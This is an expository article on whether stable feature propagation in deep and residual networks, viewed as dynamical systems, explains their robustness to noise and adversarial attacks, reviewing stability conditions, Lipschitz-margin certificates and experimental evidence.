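# Does stable feature propagation through a deep network explain its robustness to noise and adversarial attacks?

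## What stable propagation and adversarial robustness mean

A deep neural network passes its input through a sequence of layers. Each layer turns the list of numbers it receives, called features, into a new list. In an image classifier, the first list holds the pixel values, and the last holds one score for each class. The network predicts the class with the highest score. If we treat depth as time, an image's features trace a path and the network is a dynamical system, as are a pendulum and the orbiting planets. Since 2017, several researchers have used this view to argue that a network will resist noise and deliberate attacks if its propagation is stable, meaning that inputs that start close together stay close from layer to layer.

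### Adversarial examples and the size of a perturbation

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed by a small perturbation chosen to make the network misclassify it. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the name in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They looked for the smallest change that would give an image a chosen wrong label while keeping every pixel within its permitted range. An exact search is too hard, so they used an approximate one. It succeeded on every sample they tried, in every network they studied, and the altered images were hard to tell from the originals. Many of the images also fooled other networks they had trained from scratch on different data, so the weakness is unlikely to be an accident of one training run.

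Two measures of how small a perturbation is are in common use. The Euclidean norm of a perturbation δ, written ‖δ‖, is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The maximum norm is the largest absolute value among its entries. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) justifies the maximum norm by noting that storing an image with 8 bits per pixel discards anything below 1/255 of the range, so a classifier has no good reason to react to it. The two measures can differ widely. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, and if each shifts by 1/255, the maximum norm of the change is about 0.004 while its Euclidean norm is about 0.22.

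Random noise reduces accuracy much less than a deliberately chosen perturbation. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, Szegedy and colleagues reduced a small network's accuracy to 0% with changes of about 0.06 per pixel. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, about sixteen times larger, made the digits barely readable, but 51% were still classified correctly.

A linear score w·x shows why adversarial perturbations have more effect than random noise. A perturbation δ changes the score by w·δ. If the entries of δ have random signs, their contributions mostly cancel. An attacker instead gives each entry the sign of the matching weight, so the contributions add up. With n pixels, a limit of ε on the change to each, and an average weight magnitude of a, the attacker can change the score by εan, which grows with the number of pixels even though the maximum norm of δ stays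 at ε. Goodfellow and colleagues thought that deep networks are vulnerable because they behave in roughly this linear way. This explanation has not held up well. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) traced networks exactly along straight lines through the input space and found them more non-linear in adversarial directions than in random ones.

The gap between noise and attack also exists for classifiers that are not strictly linear. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved a version of it for any classifier whose decision boundary is flat or only slightly curved. Suppose the boundary lies at distance r from an image. The worst perturbation goes straight towards the boundary and has length r. A random perturbation in d dimensions runs almost parallel to the boundary, and only about 1/√d of its length is directed towards it, so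 noise has to be about √d times longer to change the label. For an image with 3,072 values, that is a factor of roughly 55. An image can therefore withstand a lot of noise while lying very close to a boundary, so a network's good performance on noisy images does not show that it resists attack. Training on noise does not close the gap either. Goodfellow and colleagues tested a network that misclassified 89.4% of the adversarial digits from a simple one-step attack. After training with random noise of the same maximum norm, it still misclassified 86.2%, whereas training on adversarial examples reduced the error to 17.9%.

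### A residual layer as one step of a differential equation

The dynamical picture fits one family of networks especially well. In a residual network each layer adds a correction to the features it receives. If y(i) stands for the features after i layers, then

y(i+1) = y(i) + h f(y(i)),

where f is the learned part of the layer and h is a positive number that scales the correction. (In practice f has different weights in each layer.) Moving y(i) to the left and dividing by h gives

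(y(i+1) − y(i)) / h = f(y(i)).

If each layer lasts for a time h, the left side is the rate at which the features change. As h shrinks, this rate becomes a derivative, and the equation becomes the ordinary differential equation dy/dt = f(y). The simplest way to solve such an equation numerically is Euler's method, which computes the slope at the current point, follows it in a straight line for a short time h, and repeats. One residual layer is one step of this method. *Stable Architectures for Deep Neural Networks* (Haber and Ruthotto, 2019; first circulated in 2017) and *Reversible Architectures for Arbitrarily Deep Residual Neural Networks* (Chang, Meng and colleagues, 2017) both base their accounts of stability on this correspondence. The original residual networks have no h, which amounts to h = 1, but the match with the differential equation is close only when h is small.

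That restriction matters for stability. Take an equation whose solutions circle the origin of a plane at one radian per unit of time. Any two points moving this way stay the same distance apart. But an Euler step of size h moves each point along a straight tangent, and so outwards, which multiplies the distance between them by √(1 + h²). Ten layers with h = 1 multiply the distance by 32, while a hundred layers with h = 0.1 cover the same stretch of time and multiply it by about 1.6. Meunier, Delattre and colleagues (2021) show more generally, in *A Dynamical System Perspective for Lipschitz Neural Networks*, that a flow can preserve distances while the plain residual network derived from it expands them.

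### Gain, and two things that go by the name of stability

The Jacobian is the matrix of derivatives that describes how a small change in the input changes the output. If J(i) is the Jacobian of f at y(i), a small perturbation δ(i) becomes approximately (I + hJ(i)) δ(i) after the layer, where I is the identity matrix. Multiplying these matrices together gives the Jacobian of the whole stack. The gain is the size of the change in the output divided by the size of the change in the input, and it depends on the image and the direction of the change. The Lipschitz constant L is the largest gain of the map between any two inputs.

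For a chain of layers, L is at most the product of the layers' own constants. Szegedy and colleagues computed such bounds for AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, and got 2.75 for the first layer and values between 3 and 11 for the other seven. Their product, leaving aside the normalisation layers, is an upper bound of close to 800,000. The actual largest gain may be far lower, because the direction that one layer stretches most is rarely the one that the next layer stretches most. Szegedy and colleagues warned that although small bounds rule out adversarial examples, large bounds do not prove that any exist.

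Writers on this subject use "stable" and "smooth" for two different properties. Path smoothness means that the features of one input change gradually and regularly from layer to layer. Input stability means that the features of two nearby inputs stay close as they pass through the layers. Neither implies the other, as two tiny examples show:

- Let f(y) = y and h = 0.1. Every layer enlarges the features by a tenth, and no path could be more regular. But the distance between two inputs grows 2.6 times in ten layers and nearly 14,000 times in a hundred.
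- Let y(i+1) = −y(i). The features leap to the opposite side of the origin at every layer, and the distance between two inputs never changes.

Haber and Ruthotto give an example of smooth but unstable propagation in a small residual network with ten identical layers, where the points (0.1, 0.1) and (−0.1, −0.1) start close together but move in opposite directions. Their notion of stability, like that of Meunier and colleagues, concerns pairs of inputs. Smoothness and stability are easy to confuse because smoothness makes the differential equation a fair description of the network, and the stability condition that Haber and Ruthotto proposed in 2017 holds only if the weights change slowly with depth. Chang and colleagues treat the two properties separately. They ensure stability through the design of the layers and encourage smoothness with a penalty during training. Much of the later dispute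 comes from treating evidence of smooth paths as evidence that perturbations stay small.

Too much input stability can also hurt classification. Another of Haber and Ruthotto's examples draws all features towards the origin. It is contractive near that point, bringing inputs closer together, and over many layers it removes the differences that a classifier needs. A network that gives every image the same scores has L = 0 but can't tell any images apart.

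### The margin inequality

What links stability to labels is the margin m, the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, proved the inequality on which much of the subject rests. If the score vector has Lipschitz constant L, then no perturbation with Euclidean norm below

m / (√2 L)

can change the label of a correctly classified input.

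A perturbation δ moves the vector of scores by at most L‖δ‖. Suppose it lowers the correct score by a and raises a rival's score by b. Both changes are entries of the same vector, so a² + b² ≤ (L‖δ‖)². The lead over that rival shrinks by a + b, which is largest under this constraint when a = b = L‖δ‖/√2, for a total of √2 L‖δ‖. The same bound holds for every rival, so the margin after the perturbation is at least m − √2 L‖δ‖, which is positive as long as ‖δ‖ < m/(√2 L).

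With L = 1 and m = 0.5, the guaranteed radius is 0.5/1.414, or about 0.35. At that distance, the correct score can fall by 0.25 and the rival's can rise by 0.25, which reduces the margin to zero. A perturbation of length 0.35 spread evenly over an image with 3,072 values between 0 and 1 changes each value by less than 2/255.

For the maximum norm, if L also measures the change in the scores by their largest entry, the radius is m/(2L), because each of the two scores can then move by the full Lε. *Estimating Neural Network Robustness via Lipschitz Constant and Architecture Sensitivity*, a 2024 paper, states the two versions side by side. (The much-used *Sorting out Lipschitz function approximation*, from 2018, asks only for a margin above Lε/2, which is too weak by a factor of four.)

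The guaranteed radius depends on the ratio of the margin m to the Lipschitz constant L, so neither a small L nor a large margin is informative by itself. Dividing all the scores by 100 makes both L and m 100 times smaller but changes no labels, including those of adversarial examples. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) compares two classifiers on one small photograph. An ordinary 56-layer residual network has a margin of 10.2, but a perturbation of size about 0.07 is enough to reduce it to zero. A network with L = 1 has a guaranteed radius of about 0.24, which corresponds to a margin of only 0.34.

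### What attacks and proofs can establish

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a network still classifies correctly under a stated attack with a stated perturbation limit. An attack searches for a harmful perturbation. Finding one proves that the input is not robust, but the search can miss a harmful perturbation that exists. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on accuracy under the worst perturbation. The bound can be very loose, for instance when a defence corrupts the gradients that guide the attack.

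Certified robust accuracy is the share of test inputs for which a calculation such as the margin inequality guarantees the correct label under every perturbation within the limit. It is a lower bound on robust accuracy, because inputs without a certificate may still be robust. The gap between the bounds from attacks and certificates can be very large. In an ordinary network that Tsuzuku and colleagues tested, the attack typically needed a perturbation of length 0.97, while the certificate typically covered perturbations only up to length 0.012. The smallest perturbation that would change the label lay somewhere in between. When they trained the same architecture for a large margin relative to L, the typical certificate rose to 1.02.

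A computed certificate can be wrong because the theorem assumes exact real numbers, while computers round them. The theorem also requires a true upper bound on L, which some common estimation methods do not provide. Brau and colleagues describe a demonstration in which flawed software certified 98.42% of the MNIST test images at a radius of 1.58, although attacks succeeded well within that radius.

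### Three strengths of the claim

The claim that stable propagation explains robustness can mean that stability is sufficient for robustness, that it is necessary, or that ordinary networks are vulnerable because they lack it.

Stable propagation is provably sufficient for robustness when the map from the input to the scores has a small L relative to the margin. Many stability results are weaker. Some cover only the middle of the network, and others guarantee good behaviour for "small enough" perturbations without specifying a size. An attacker can use perturbations up to a fixed size, which such a guarantee may not cover.

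The inequality does not show that robustness requires a small L. Adding the same rapidly varying quantity to all the scores of a robust classifier can make L arbitrarily large without changing any label. Robustness requires low gain only in the directions that alter the differences between scores. Haber and Ruthotto, and Chang and colleagues, call stability necessary but not sufficient for a network to generalise well. Generalising well means performing well on new data, which is a less strict demand than resisting a worst-case attack.

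The explanatory claim is the hardest to test. Haber and Ruthotto write that networks with unstable propagation are very sensitive to small perturbations like those in adversarial attacks, and Chang and colleagues make the same connection. But a small perturbation can flip a label predicted with a decent margin only if the network has high gain somewhere. If the label flips at distance r, the inequality implies that L is at least m/(√2 r), which is about 100 for the 56-layer network above. Finding high gain in a vulnerable network therefore only restates the vulnerability. To explain it, one would have to show that the amplification arises from how features propagate through the layers, and that removing it there makes the network robust and keeps it accurate.

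## Residual networks designed to be stable

Haber and Ruthotto proposed keeping a residual network from amplifying small perturbations by restricting its weights so that the underlying differential equation is stable. Chang and colleagues, including Haber and Ruthotto, developed the idea into networks that match ordinary ones on small photographs. Both papers rely on a condition on eigenvalues.

### The eigenvalue condition

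An eigenvector of a matrix is a direction that the matrix stretches without turning, and its eigenvalue λ is the stretch factor. If the Jacobian of f is constant, a perturbation along an eigenvector changes in proportion to e^(λt), so it grows when λ is positive and shrinks when λ is negative. Eigenvalues can also be complex numbers. The real part then sets the rate of growth and the imaginary part the speed of rotation. Haber and Ruthotto therefore require

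Re λ ≤ 0

for every eigenvalue of the Jacobian at every depth, provided that the weights change slowly from layer to layer. Chang and colleagues state the same condition without that proviso and call it sufficient for stability.

A real network takes steps of size h, and one layer multiplies a perturbation along an eigenvector by 1 + hλ. The discrete condition is therefore

|1 + hλ| ≤ 1.

This condition is stricter. With λ = −30 and h = 0.1, the differential equation damps the perturbation quickly, but each layer multiplies it by −2.

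Haber and Ruthotto analyse a simplified network with f(y) = σ(Ky + b), where K is a weight matrix, b is a vector of biases and σ is an activation function, such as tanh, that acts on each entry separately. (Their notation transposes K.) The Jacobian is DK, where the diagonal matrix D holds the slopes of σ at the current features. Because these slopes are never negative, Haber and Ruthotto replace the condition on DK with the same condition on K alone. That step is not valid in general. For example, if K has the rows (1, −2) and (3, −2), its eigenvalues have real part −0.5. But if the first unit's slope is 1 and the second's is 0.1, the second row of DK is (0.3, −0.2), and the eigenvalues of DK have real part +0.4. A proof in the appendix by Chang and colleagues shows that the step is valid for the matrices Haber and Ruthotto finally chose.

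### Growing, decaying and rotating features

Haber and Ruthotto illustrate the condition with three small networks. Each has two features (a, b), ten identical layers, tanh activation and h = 0.1. The table shows what happens to two of their inputs, (0.1, 0.1) and (−0.1, −0.1), which start 0.28 apart.

| Eigenvalues | Correction that each layer adds to (a, b) | Distance after ten layers |
|---|---|---|
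| 2 and 2 | 0.1 · (tanh 2a, tanh(2b − 2a)) | 1.21 |
| −2 and −2 | 0.1 · (tanh(2b − 2a), −tanh 2b) | 0.08 |
| i and −i | 0.1 · (tanh b, −tanh a) | 0.30 |

In the first network, the input (0.1, 0.1) ends up near (0.54, −0.27) and its partner ends up at the mirror image, so the small difference between them becomes large. The second network pulls both inputs towards the origin. The third rotates them by about one radian and leaves the distance between them almost unchanged.

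The second network satisfies the stability condition, but Haber and Ruthotto reject it because a hundred such layers would leave the two inputs only about a billionth apart. The network is also hard to train, because changing the early weights barely affects the output, so the gradients vanish. Haber and Ruthotto compare training it to running the spread of heat backwards. For these reasons, Chang and colleagues call stability necessary but not sufficient for good generalisation. Haber and Ruthotto think mild decay may still help with noisy inputs, but they aim for eigenvalues with a real part close to zero.

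Uniform decay would not help against an attack either, since it shrinks the margin along with the perturbation. To help, the decay would have to shrink the attacker's directions more than the differences between classes.

### Antisymmetric and Hamiltonian layers

A matrix A is antisymmetric if swapping its rows and columns reverses the sign of every entry. Its eigenvalues are all purely imaginary, so the linear equation dy/dt = Ay only rotates the features. Haber and Ruthotto set A = (K − Kᵀ)/2, where K is any square matrix and Kᵀ is its transpose, so training can adjust K freely. *Adversarial Robustness of Stabilized NeuralODEs Might be from Obfuscated Gradients* (2020) later reused this design in a network called SONet.

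Their other main design borrows from mechanics. A Hamiltonian system describes motion through positions and momenta and conserves a quantity H, the energy, as long as H itself does not change with time. Haber and Ruthotto split the features into two parts, Y and Z, which play these roles:

dY/dt = σ(KZ + b),  dZ/dt = −σ(KᵀY + b).

The weight matrix of the combined system is antisymmetric for any K, even one that isn't square. Chang and colleagues found this version too limited in what it could represent, so they gave each part a second multiplication by the transposed weights. Y then changes at the rate K₁ᵀσ(K₁Z + b₁), and the rate for Z has a similar form, with a minus sign and its own weights. Their networks are also reversible, which means the computer can reconstruct each layer's features from the next layer's instead of storing them all.

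A system can conserve energy while nearby inputs drift apart. Two pendulums released from slightly different heights each conserve their own energy, but the higher one swings more slowly, so they fall out of step. *Stable neural networks and connections to continuous dynamical systems* (2025) notes that the flow of a Hamiltonian system is a symplectic map, a kind of map that preserves certain areas. The Jacobian of such a map stretches and shrinks in matched pairs, so if it shrinks one direction by a factor of five, it stretches another by the same factor. The largest gain can therefore never fall below 1, which prevents perturbations from dying out in every direction at once, but this property doesn't limit their growth. The property suits stable training, the purpose for which the paper presents Hamiltonian layers.

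### Why negative eigenvalues do not prevent growth

The equation dy/dt = Ay, where A has the rows (−1, 10) and (0, −1), passes the test because both eigenvalues are −1. But the second feature feeds into the first with a weight of 10, so a perturbation (0, 1) becomes e^(−t) · (10t, 1). At time 1 this is about (3.7, 0.4), which is 3.7 times its original length, and it stays longer than it started until about time 3.6. Eigenvalues describe how a linear system behaves in the long run, but a network ends after a fixed number of layers, possibly while the perturbation is still enlarged.

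This can happen whenever a matrix is non-normal, meaning that it lacks a full set of perpendicular eigenvectors. Nothing in training makes ordinary weight matrices normal.

*Contractivity of neural ODEs* (Guglielmi, De Marinis and colleagues, 2024) uses a condition that bounds the distance between the features of two inputs. Let d be the difference between the features and g the difference between their rates of change. Half the squared distance then changes at the rate d·g. If d·g ≤ μ‖d‖² for every pair of inputs, the distance after time t is at most e^(μt) times the initial distance. When g = Jd for a matrix J, the smallest μ that satisfies this condition is the largest eigenvalue of the symmetric part of J, (J + Jᵀ)/2, which is called the logarithmic norm of J. If the logarithmic norm of the Jacobian is zero or negative at every point, the distance between the features of any two inputs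 never increases.

The symmetric part of A has the rows (−1, 5) and (5, −1), so the logarithmic norm is 4. This bounds the growth factor at time 1 by e⁴, or about 55, while the true factor is 3.7. A positive logarithmic norm therefore means that some perturbation grows at first, but it does not imply large growth over the whole depth.

Enforcing the condition can bring back the strong decay that Haber and Ruthotto wanted to avoid. Guglielmi and colleagues enforce it by subtracting the same number from every diagonal entry of the weight matrix. For A, the number is 4, which turns both eigenvalues into −5. At time 1, every distance is then at most 7% of what it was at the start. De Marinis and Guglielmi (2025), in *Improving the robustness of neural ODEs with minimal weight perturbation*, instead search for the smallest change to the weight matrices that achieves the desired bound.

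The activation function makes the condition harder to meet, because it must hold for DK with every possible combination of slopes. Guglielmi and colleagues give a three-by-three matrix whose logarithmic norm is about −0.21 when all slopes equal 1 but becomes positive if one slope drops below 0.80. The slope of tanh can come arbitrarily close to zero, and that of the ReLU activation, max(0, x), is exactly zero for negative inputs. With slopes this small, no layer of the form σ(Ky + b) can satisfy the condition for all combinations unless K is diagonal. This is because, if the first unit has a slope of 1 and the others have a slope of 0, the symmetric part of DK contains the block with rows (k₁₁, k₁₂/2) and (k₁₂/2, 0). The block's determinant is −k₁₂²/4, so it has a positive eigenvalue unless k₁₂ is zero. Guglielmi and colleagues use a custom activation whose slope never falls below 0.1.

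The antisymmetric design also has this problem. For example, if K has rows (0, −1) and (1, 0), and the first unit has slope 1 and the second has slope 1/4, the eigenvalues of DK are ±i/2. These are still purely imaginary, but perturbations now follow an ellipse instead of a circle. A quarter-turn takes (0, 1) to (−2, 0), which doubles its length. If the two slopes then swap, the next quarter-turn doubles it again, to (0, −4). The perturbation can keep doubling for as long as the slopes keep swapping at the right moments, even though the eigenvalues stay purely imaginary. The eigenvalue condition therefore does not rule out this kind of growth, though whether it happens in trained networks is an empirical question. Haber and Ruthotto acknowledge that a more accurate condition requires other quantities, called kinematic eigenvalues.

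A different arrangement of the weights satisfies the stronger condition. *Forward Stability of ResNet and Its Variants* (Zhang and Schaeffer, 2018) studies a layer whose correction is −Aᵀσ(Ax + b), with ReLU as σ. The correction's Jacobian is −AᵀDA, where D is the diagonal matrix of ReLU slopes. This Jacobian is symmetric and has no positive eigenvalue for any combination of slopes, so distances cannot grow. For an unrestricted residual layer with two weight matrices, the paper's bound on distances grows exponentially with depth, at a rate set by the product of the matrices' norms. Later designs use orthogonal or contractive layers for the same purpose.

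### What a finite step adds

An Euler step adds some expansion of its own, because it turns the squared distance ‖d‖² into

‖d‖² + 2h d·g + h²‖g‖².

The last term is never negative. To cancel it, d·g must be at most −h‖g‖²/2, so an equation that only preserves distances is not enough. *Structure preserving deep learning* (2020) notes more generally that explicit methods such as Euler's need a different condition from the differential equation's, and a limit on the step. In Zhang and Schaeffer's symmetric layer, where the step is 1, it is enough that A stretches no vector by more than a factor of √2.

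For a pure rotation, d·g is zero, so every Euler step moves the inputs apart. With eigenvalues ±i and h = 0.1, ten linear layers increase distances by about 5%, which is why the rotating pair in the table ends 0.30 apart instead of 0.28. No step size removes this expansion, so any antisymmetric layer that rotates its inputs violates Haber and Ruthotto's condition |1 + hλ| ≤ 1.

They were aware of this and added damping. Their layer uses (K − Kᵀ − γI)/2, where a small γ moves every eigenvalue from iω to iω − γ/2. For a slow rotation with ω = 1 and h = 0.1, a γ of about 0.1 is enough to keep the layer stable. At ω = 5, γ must be about 2.7, which shrinks features that don't rotate to 24% of their size after ten layers. Once hω exceeds 1, no amount of damping can make the layer stable.

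The Hamiltonian networks avoid most of this problem by using the Verlet method, which updates Y first and then uses the new Y to update Z. Chang and colleagues analyse a linear layer that adds βZ to Y and then adds α times the new Y to Z. The features stay bounded at any depth if αβ lies between −4 and 0. For a rotation at speed ω, that means hω must be below 2, while Euler's method doesn't keep the features bounded at any h. When Haber and Ruthotto ran small networks of this type for 5,000 identical layers, the features neither exploded nor vanished.

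### What the experiments measured

Neither founding paper reports tests with adversarial attacks or noisy images. Haber and Ruthotto measured accuracy on three artificial problems with points in the plane and on the MNIST digits. With 16 layers, the error on 10,000 held-out digits was 1.53% for the ordinary residual network, 1.38% for the antisymmetric one and 1.58% for the Hamiltonian one. The ordinary network misclassified 15 more digits than the antisymmetric one. The 16 layers covered a total time of 6, so the step size h was 0.375. At that step size, Euler's method without damping makes a vector rotating with ω = 1 almost three times as long by the last layer.

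Chang and colleagues compared Hamiltonian and ordinary networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes. A 218-layer Hamiltonian network reached 94.02% accuracy, against 94.26% for a 110-layer ordinary network with about as many parameters. At a depth of 1,202 layers, the Hamiltonian network reached 93.84%, against 92.07% for the ordinary network, with half the parameters. The differences were largest when training data were scarce. With 3% or 4% of the training images, the Hamiltonian network's accuracy was up to 13% higher. Chang and colleagues attribute this robustness to the stability of the architecture, but it is robustness to a small training set, not to perturbed images.

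Zhang and Schaeffer tested noise by training their networks on clean CIFAR-10 images and adding Gaussian noise to the test images. At the higher noise level, the accuracy of a 38-layer network with the symmetric layer fell from 89.0% to 59.9%. They compared it with a 36-layer network, with slightly fewer parameters, whose design limits the size of the features but not the distance between inputs. Its accuracy fell from 90.7% to 56.7%. The difference is in the direction the theory predicts, but it is small compared with the accuracy both networks lost. Training only penalised large weights and did not enforce the limit of √2, so the trained network may not have had the property that the theorem requires. The noise test did not include an ordinary residual network or an adversarial attack.

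Guglielmi and colleagues later attacked a network credited to Haber and Ruthotto. They trained several MNIST classifiers around a neural ODE, a block whose output is the solution of a differential equation with a learned right-hand side, and attacked them with the single-step gradient method of Goodfellow and colleagues. The unconstrained classifier had 97.1% accuracy on clean digits and 48.9% under an attack limited to 0.05 per pixel. The classifier they describe as antisymmetric had 93.2% on clean digits and 49.7% under attack, and the one with a controlled logarithmic norm had 96.8% and 70.2%.

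The comparison favours the logarithmic norm, but it is not a clean test of Haber and Ruthotto's design. The equation printed for the "antisymmetric" classifier is −Aᵀσ(Ax + b), which has the form of Zhang and Schaeffer's symmetric layer. If the experiment used that equation, the block could not expand distances in continuous time, yet the classifier withstood the attack no better than the unconstrained one. One possible reason is that the stability condition does not cover the learned layers before and after the block, so both can amplify a perturbation. The first compresses the 784 pixels to 64 features, and the second turns the block's output into scores. The one-step attack is also weak, so all these accuracies are loose upper bounds on robust accuracy.

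## Straight feature paths in trained residual networks

Haber and Ruthotto restricted the weights of a residual network to make its propagation well behaved. Later measurements suggest that ordinary training partly achieves the same effect. In residual networks trained without the restriction, an image's features come to follow a fairly straight line from layer to layer. This is a form of path smoothness, so researchers can use these networks to test whether such smoothness protects against attack.

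### How straight the paths are

Gai and Zhang (2021), in *Deep Residual Networks Learn the Geodesic Curve in the Wasserstein Space*, measured straightness with a line-shape score. An image's features take one step at each of n layers. Gai and Zhang rescaled every step to length 1, laid the steps end to end, and divided n by the distance between the two ends of this rescaled path. A perfectly straight path scores 1. In a space with many dimensions, steps in unrelated directions are almost perpendicular, so the rescaled path ends about √n from its start and the score is also about √n. A score above √n means that the steps partly cancel.

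Gai and Zhang compared residual networks with plain ones, in which each layer replaces the features instead of adding a correction to them. They also varied the weight decay, a penalty on large weights during training. The table lists some of their scores alongside √n.

| Network | Steps | Line-shape score | √n |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual, MNIST | 5 | 1.12 | 2.2 |
| Residual, CIFAR-10, no weight decay | 10 | 3.79 | 3.2 |
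| Residual, CIFAR-10, weight decay 0.01 | 10 | 2.25 | 3.2 |
| Plain, CIFAR-10, weight decay 0.01 | 10 | 6.71 | 3.2 |

Of these, only the MNIST path is close to straight. With ten steps, a score of 2.25 corresponds to a typical angle of about 84 degrees between two steps, compared with 90 degrees for unrelated directions. The path was straighter than this angle suggests, because it was only 1.24 times as long as the straight line between its ends. The two measures disagree because the steps differ greatly in length. In a ten-block residual network trained with the same weight decay on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, the last four blocks covered 85% of the path.

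More accurate residual networks, with five blocks at each of four successive image resolutions, had average scores between 1.2 and 1.9 and classified up to 95.5% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly. But a network can be accurate without a straight path. When both were trained with weight decay 0.01, the plain network, whose features zigzagged, classified 88.9% of the test images correctly, and the ten-block residual network 88.5%.

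*Transformer Block Coupling and its Correlation with Generalization in LLMs* (Aubry, Meng and colleagues, 2024) extended the measurement to transformers, the networks behind current language models. A transformer splits text into short pieces called tokens, and each of its blocks adds a correction to the features of every token. In more than 30 language models, the average line-shape score was 4.25 after training and 6.54 with random weights. For comparison, √n is 5.7 for a model with 32 blocks, as many of these have. Training therefore makes the paths straighter, but still far from straight.

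The steps are also spaced differently. In most of the language models, the features grow by roughly the same factor at each block, so the steps get longer with depth, as in the earlier example where every layer enlarges the features by a tenth.

### Why training might straighten them

Gai and Zhang explain the straightening through optimal transport, the problem of moving one distribution of points onto another with the least total movement. If movement is measured by squared distance, the optimal solution moves every point in a straight line at constant speed. A residual layer with zero weights leaves the features unchanged, so a penalty on the weights also discourages movement. The same penalty does not have this effect in a plain layer, where zero weights erase the features. The argument proves only that small weights limit how far the features move, not that training finds the optimal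 transport.

Their own test of the explanation gave mixed results. For a set of images, they computed the optimal transport pairing between the features entering the residual blocks and the features leaving them, then counted how many images were paired with their own output. On MNIST, 96% were. In the ten-block CIFAR-10 network, the share was 83% with weight decay 0.001 but only 1% with weight decay 0.01, even though the stronger decay produced straighter paths and raised test accuracy from 70.3% to 88.5%. Paths can evidently become straighter while the map as a whole moves away from optimal transport. In the networks with four resolutions, the average share stayed above 75%.

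*A Principle of Least Action for the Training of Neural Networks* (2020) turns the idea into a training method that minimises the sum of the squared steps over all layers and training images, subject to fitting the labels. Even then, the best path need not be straight. *Hamiltonian Mechanics of Feature Learning* (2024) analyses the leaky residual network, a variant whose training cost also favours features that occupy few dimensions. When such a network is very deep, the best solution can be a long, indirect path in which the features jump into a low-dimensional space, stay there for most of the layers, and jump out near the end.

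None of this limits the gain, because the transport cost depends on how far each image moves, not on what happens to its neighbours. For example, the map from y to y + 0.01 sin(1000y) moves no point by more than 0.01, but its gain near y = 0 is 11.

Gai and Zhang nevertheless argue that optimal transport protects a network against noise, because it keeps paths apart. Suppose two images start a distance p apart and end a distance q apart. If the network's map is an optimal transport map and the paths are straight, they prove that the images are never closer than

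pq / √(p² + q²)

along the way. This stops well-separated images from being mixed up in the middle of the network, much as the non-crossing trajectories of a neural ODE do. But the theorem gives a lower limit on distance. Resistance to attack requires an upper limit on the distance between an image and its perturbed copy.

### Straight paths with a large gain

A network can amplify noise even when its feature paths are straight. Suppose n layers move a one-dimensional feature y to 10y in equal steps of 9y/n. Every path is straight and evenly spaced, but the inputs 1.0 and 1.1 end up at 10 and 11, so the gain is 10. The map is also an optimal transport map, as is every increasing map on a line. Gai and Zhang's theorem guarantees that these two inputs stay at least 0.0995 apart, but robustness requires a limit on how far apart they can move.

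Stretching all directions equally also enlarges the margin, so the layers make the network more vulnerable only when they stretch some directions more than others. For example, suppose the layers move the features (a, b) in equal steps to (a, 10b), and the class depends on whether the sum of the two final features is positive. The input (1, 0.1) then moves to (1, 1), well inside the positive class. If an attacker lowers b by 0.21, the input becomes (1, −0.11), which moves to (1, −1.1) and changes class. Both paths are straight and evenly spaced. If the same rule applied directly to the original features, the attacker would have to lower b by more than 1.1.

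Trained networks have a related structure. *Residual Alignment* (Li and Papyan, 2024) examined the Jacobian of the correction that each residual layer adds. Any matrix turns some set of perpendicular input directions into perpendicular output directions and stretches each one by a factor called a singular value. Li and Papyan found that the most strongly stretched directions were nearly the same at a layer's input and output, and from layer to layer. The largest singular value shrank roughly as 1/i, where i is the layer number, though in the network for which they report a fit, this began only after the fifth block.

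Li and Papyan trained their networks, most of which had 16 residual blocks, on five image collections with strong weight decay, which strengthens the alignment. On CIFAR-10, the two convolutional designs, whose layers apply the same small filters across the whole image, reached 88.5% and 87.3% test accuracy. The alignment was absent before training, and it did not appear in eight-block networks from which they had removed the skip connections, the links that carry a layer's input forward so that the layer only adds a correction.

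For two classes, they prove that exact alignment produces straight, evenly spaced paths. The proof assumes that each layer acts as a linear map and stretches only one direction, u. Layer i multiplies the part of the features along u by 1 + 1/i and leaves the rest alone. Over the first k layers, the factors multiply to

2 × 3/2 × 4/3 × … × (k + 1)/k = k + 1,

so the features move the same distance along u at every layer. The difference between two inputs obeys the same equation. In 16 such layers, the part of a perturbation that lies along u therefore becomes 17 times as large. The mechanism that makes the path straight also makes the gain grow with depth. As in the one-dimensional example, this growth may enlarge the margin as well, because u is the direction that separates the classes.

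Li and Papyan found the regular pattern at the training images. When they computed the Jacobians on the classification boundary instead, they found exponential growth with depth. An attack pushes an image towards that boundary, so a regular path at the original image is weak evidence about the region the attack reaches.

### Attacks on networks of this kind

Unlike Li and Papyan or Aubry and colleagues, Gai and Zhang attacked their networks, but only with the one-step gradient method of Goodfellow and colleagues. On CIFAR-100, a residual network with four resolutions lost accuracy more slowly than the corresponding plain network under both this attack and random noise. They attribute this to the geometry of the residual network's paths. However, removing the skip connections changes much more than the straightness of the path, and the one-step attack is weak. A better test would be to attack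 residual networks with different line-shape scores, using a strong attack and otherwise similar training.

None of the three studies reports both straightness and robust accuracy under a strong attack for the same network. The evidence that ordinary residual networks are easy to fool comes from other models, such as the 56-layer network of Brau and colleagues. Straight paths therefore don't guarantee robustness to attack. Determining how often trained networks combine straight paths with a large gain requires measuring how perturbations grow through the layers.

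*Adversarial Sample Detection Through Neural Network Transport Dynamics* (2023) uses the least-action penalty in networks meant to detect adversarial inputs. Detection may benefit if clean images follow regular paths and attacked ones do not, but detecting an attacked image is not the same as classifying it correctly.

### Features that change during training

Ruan, Gai and Zhang (2025), in *Feature Dynamics as Implicit Data Augmentation*, start from the straight paths and ask how a network generalises to the region around them. They use "feature dynamics" to mean how the features of a fixed image change during training, rather than from layer to layer. They hypothesise that the early layers, which keep changing, pass the later layers many slightly different versions of each image, much as extra training data would.

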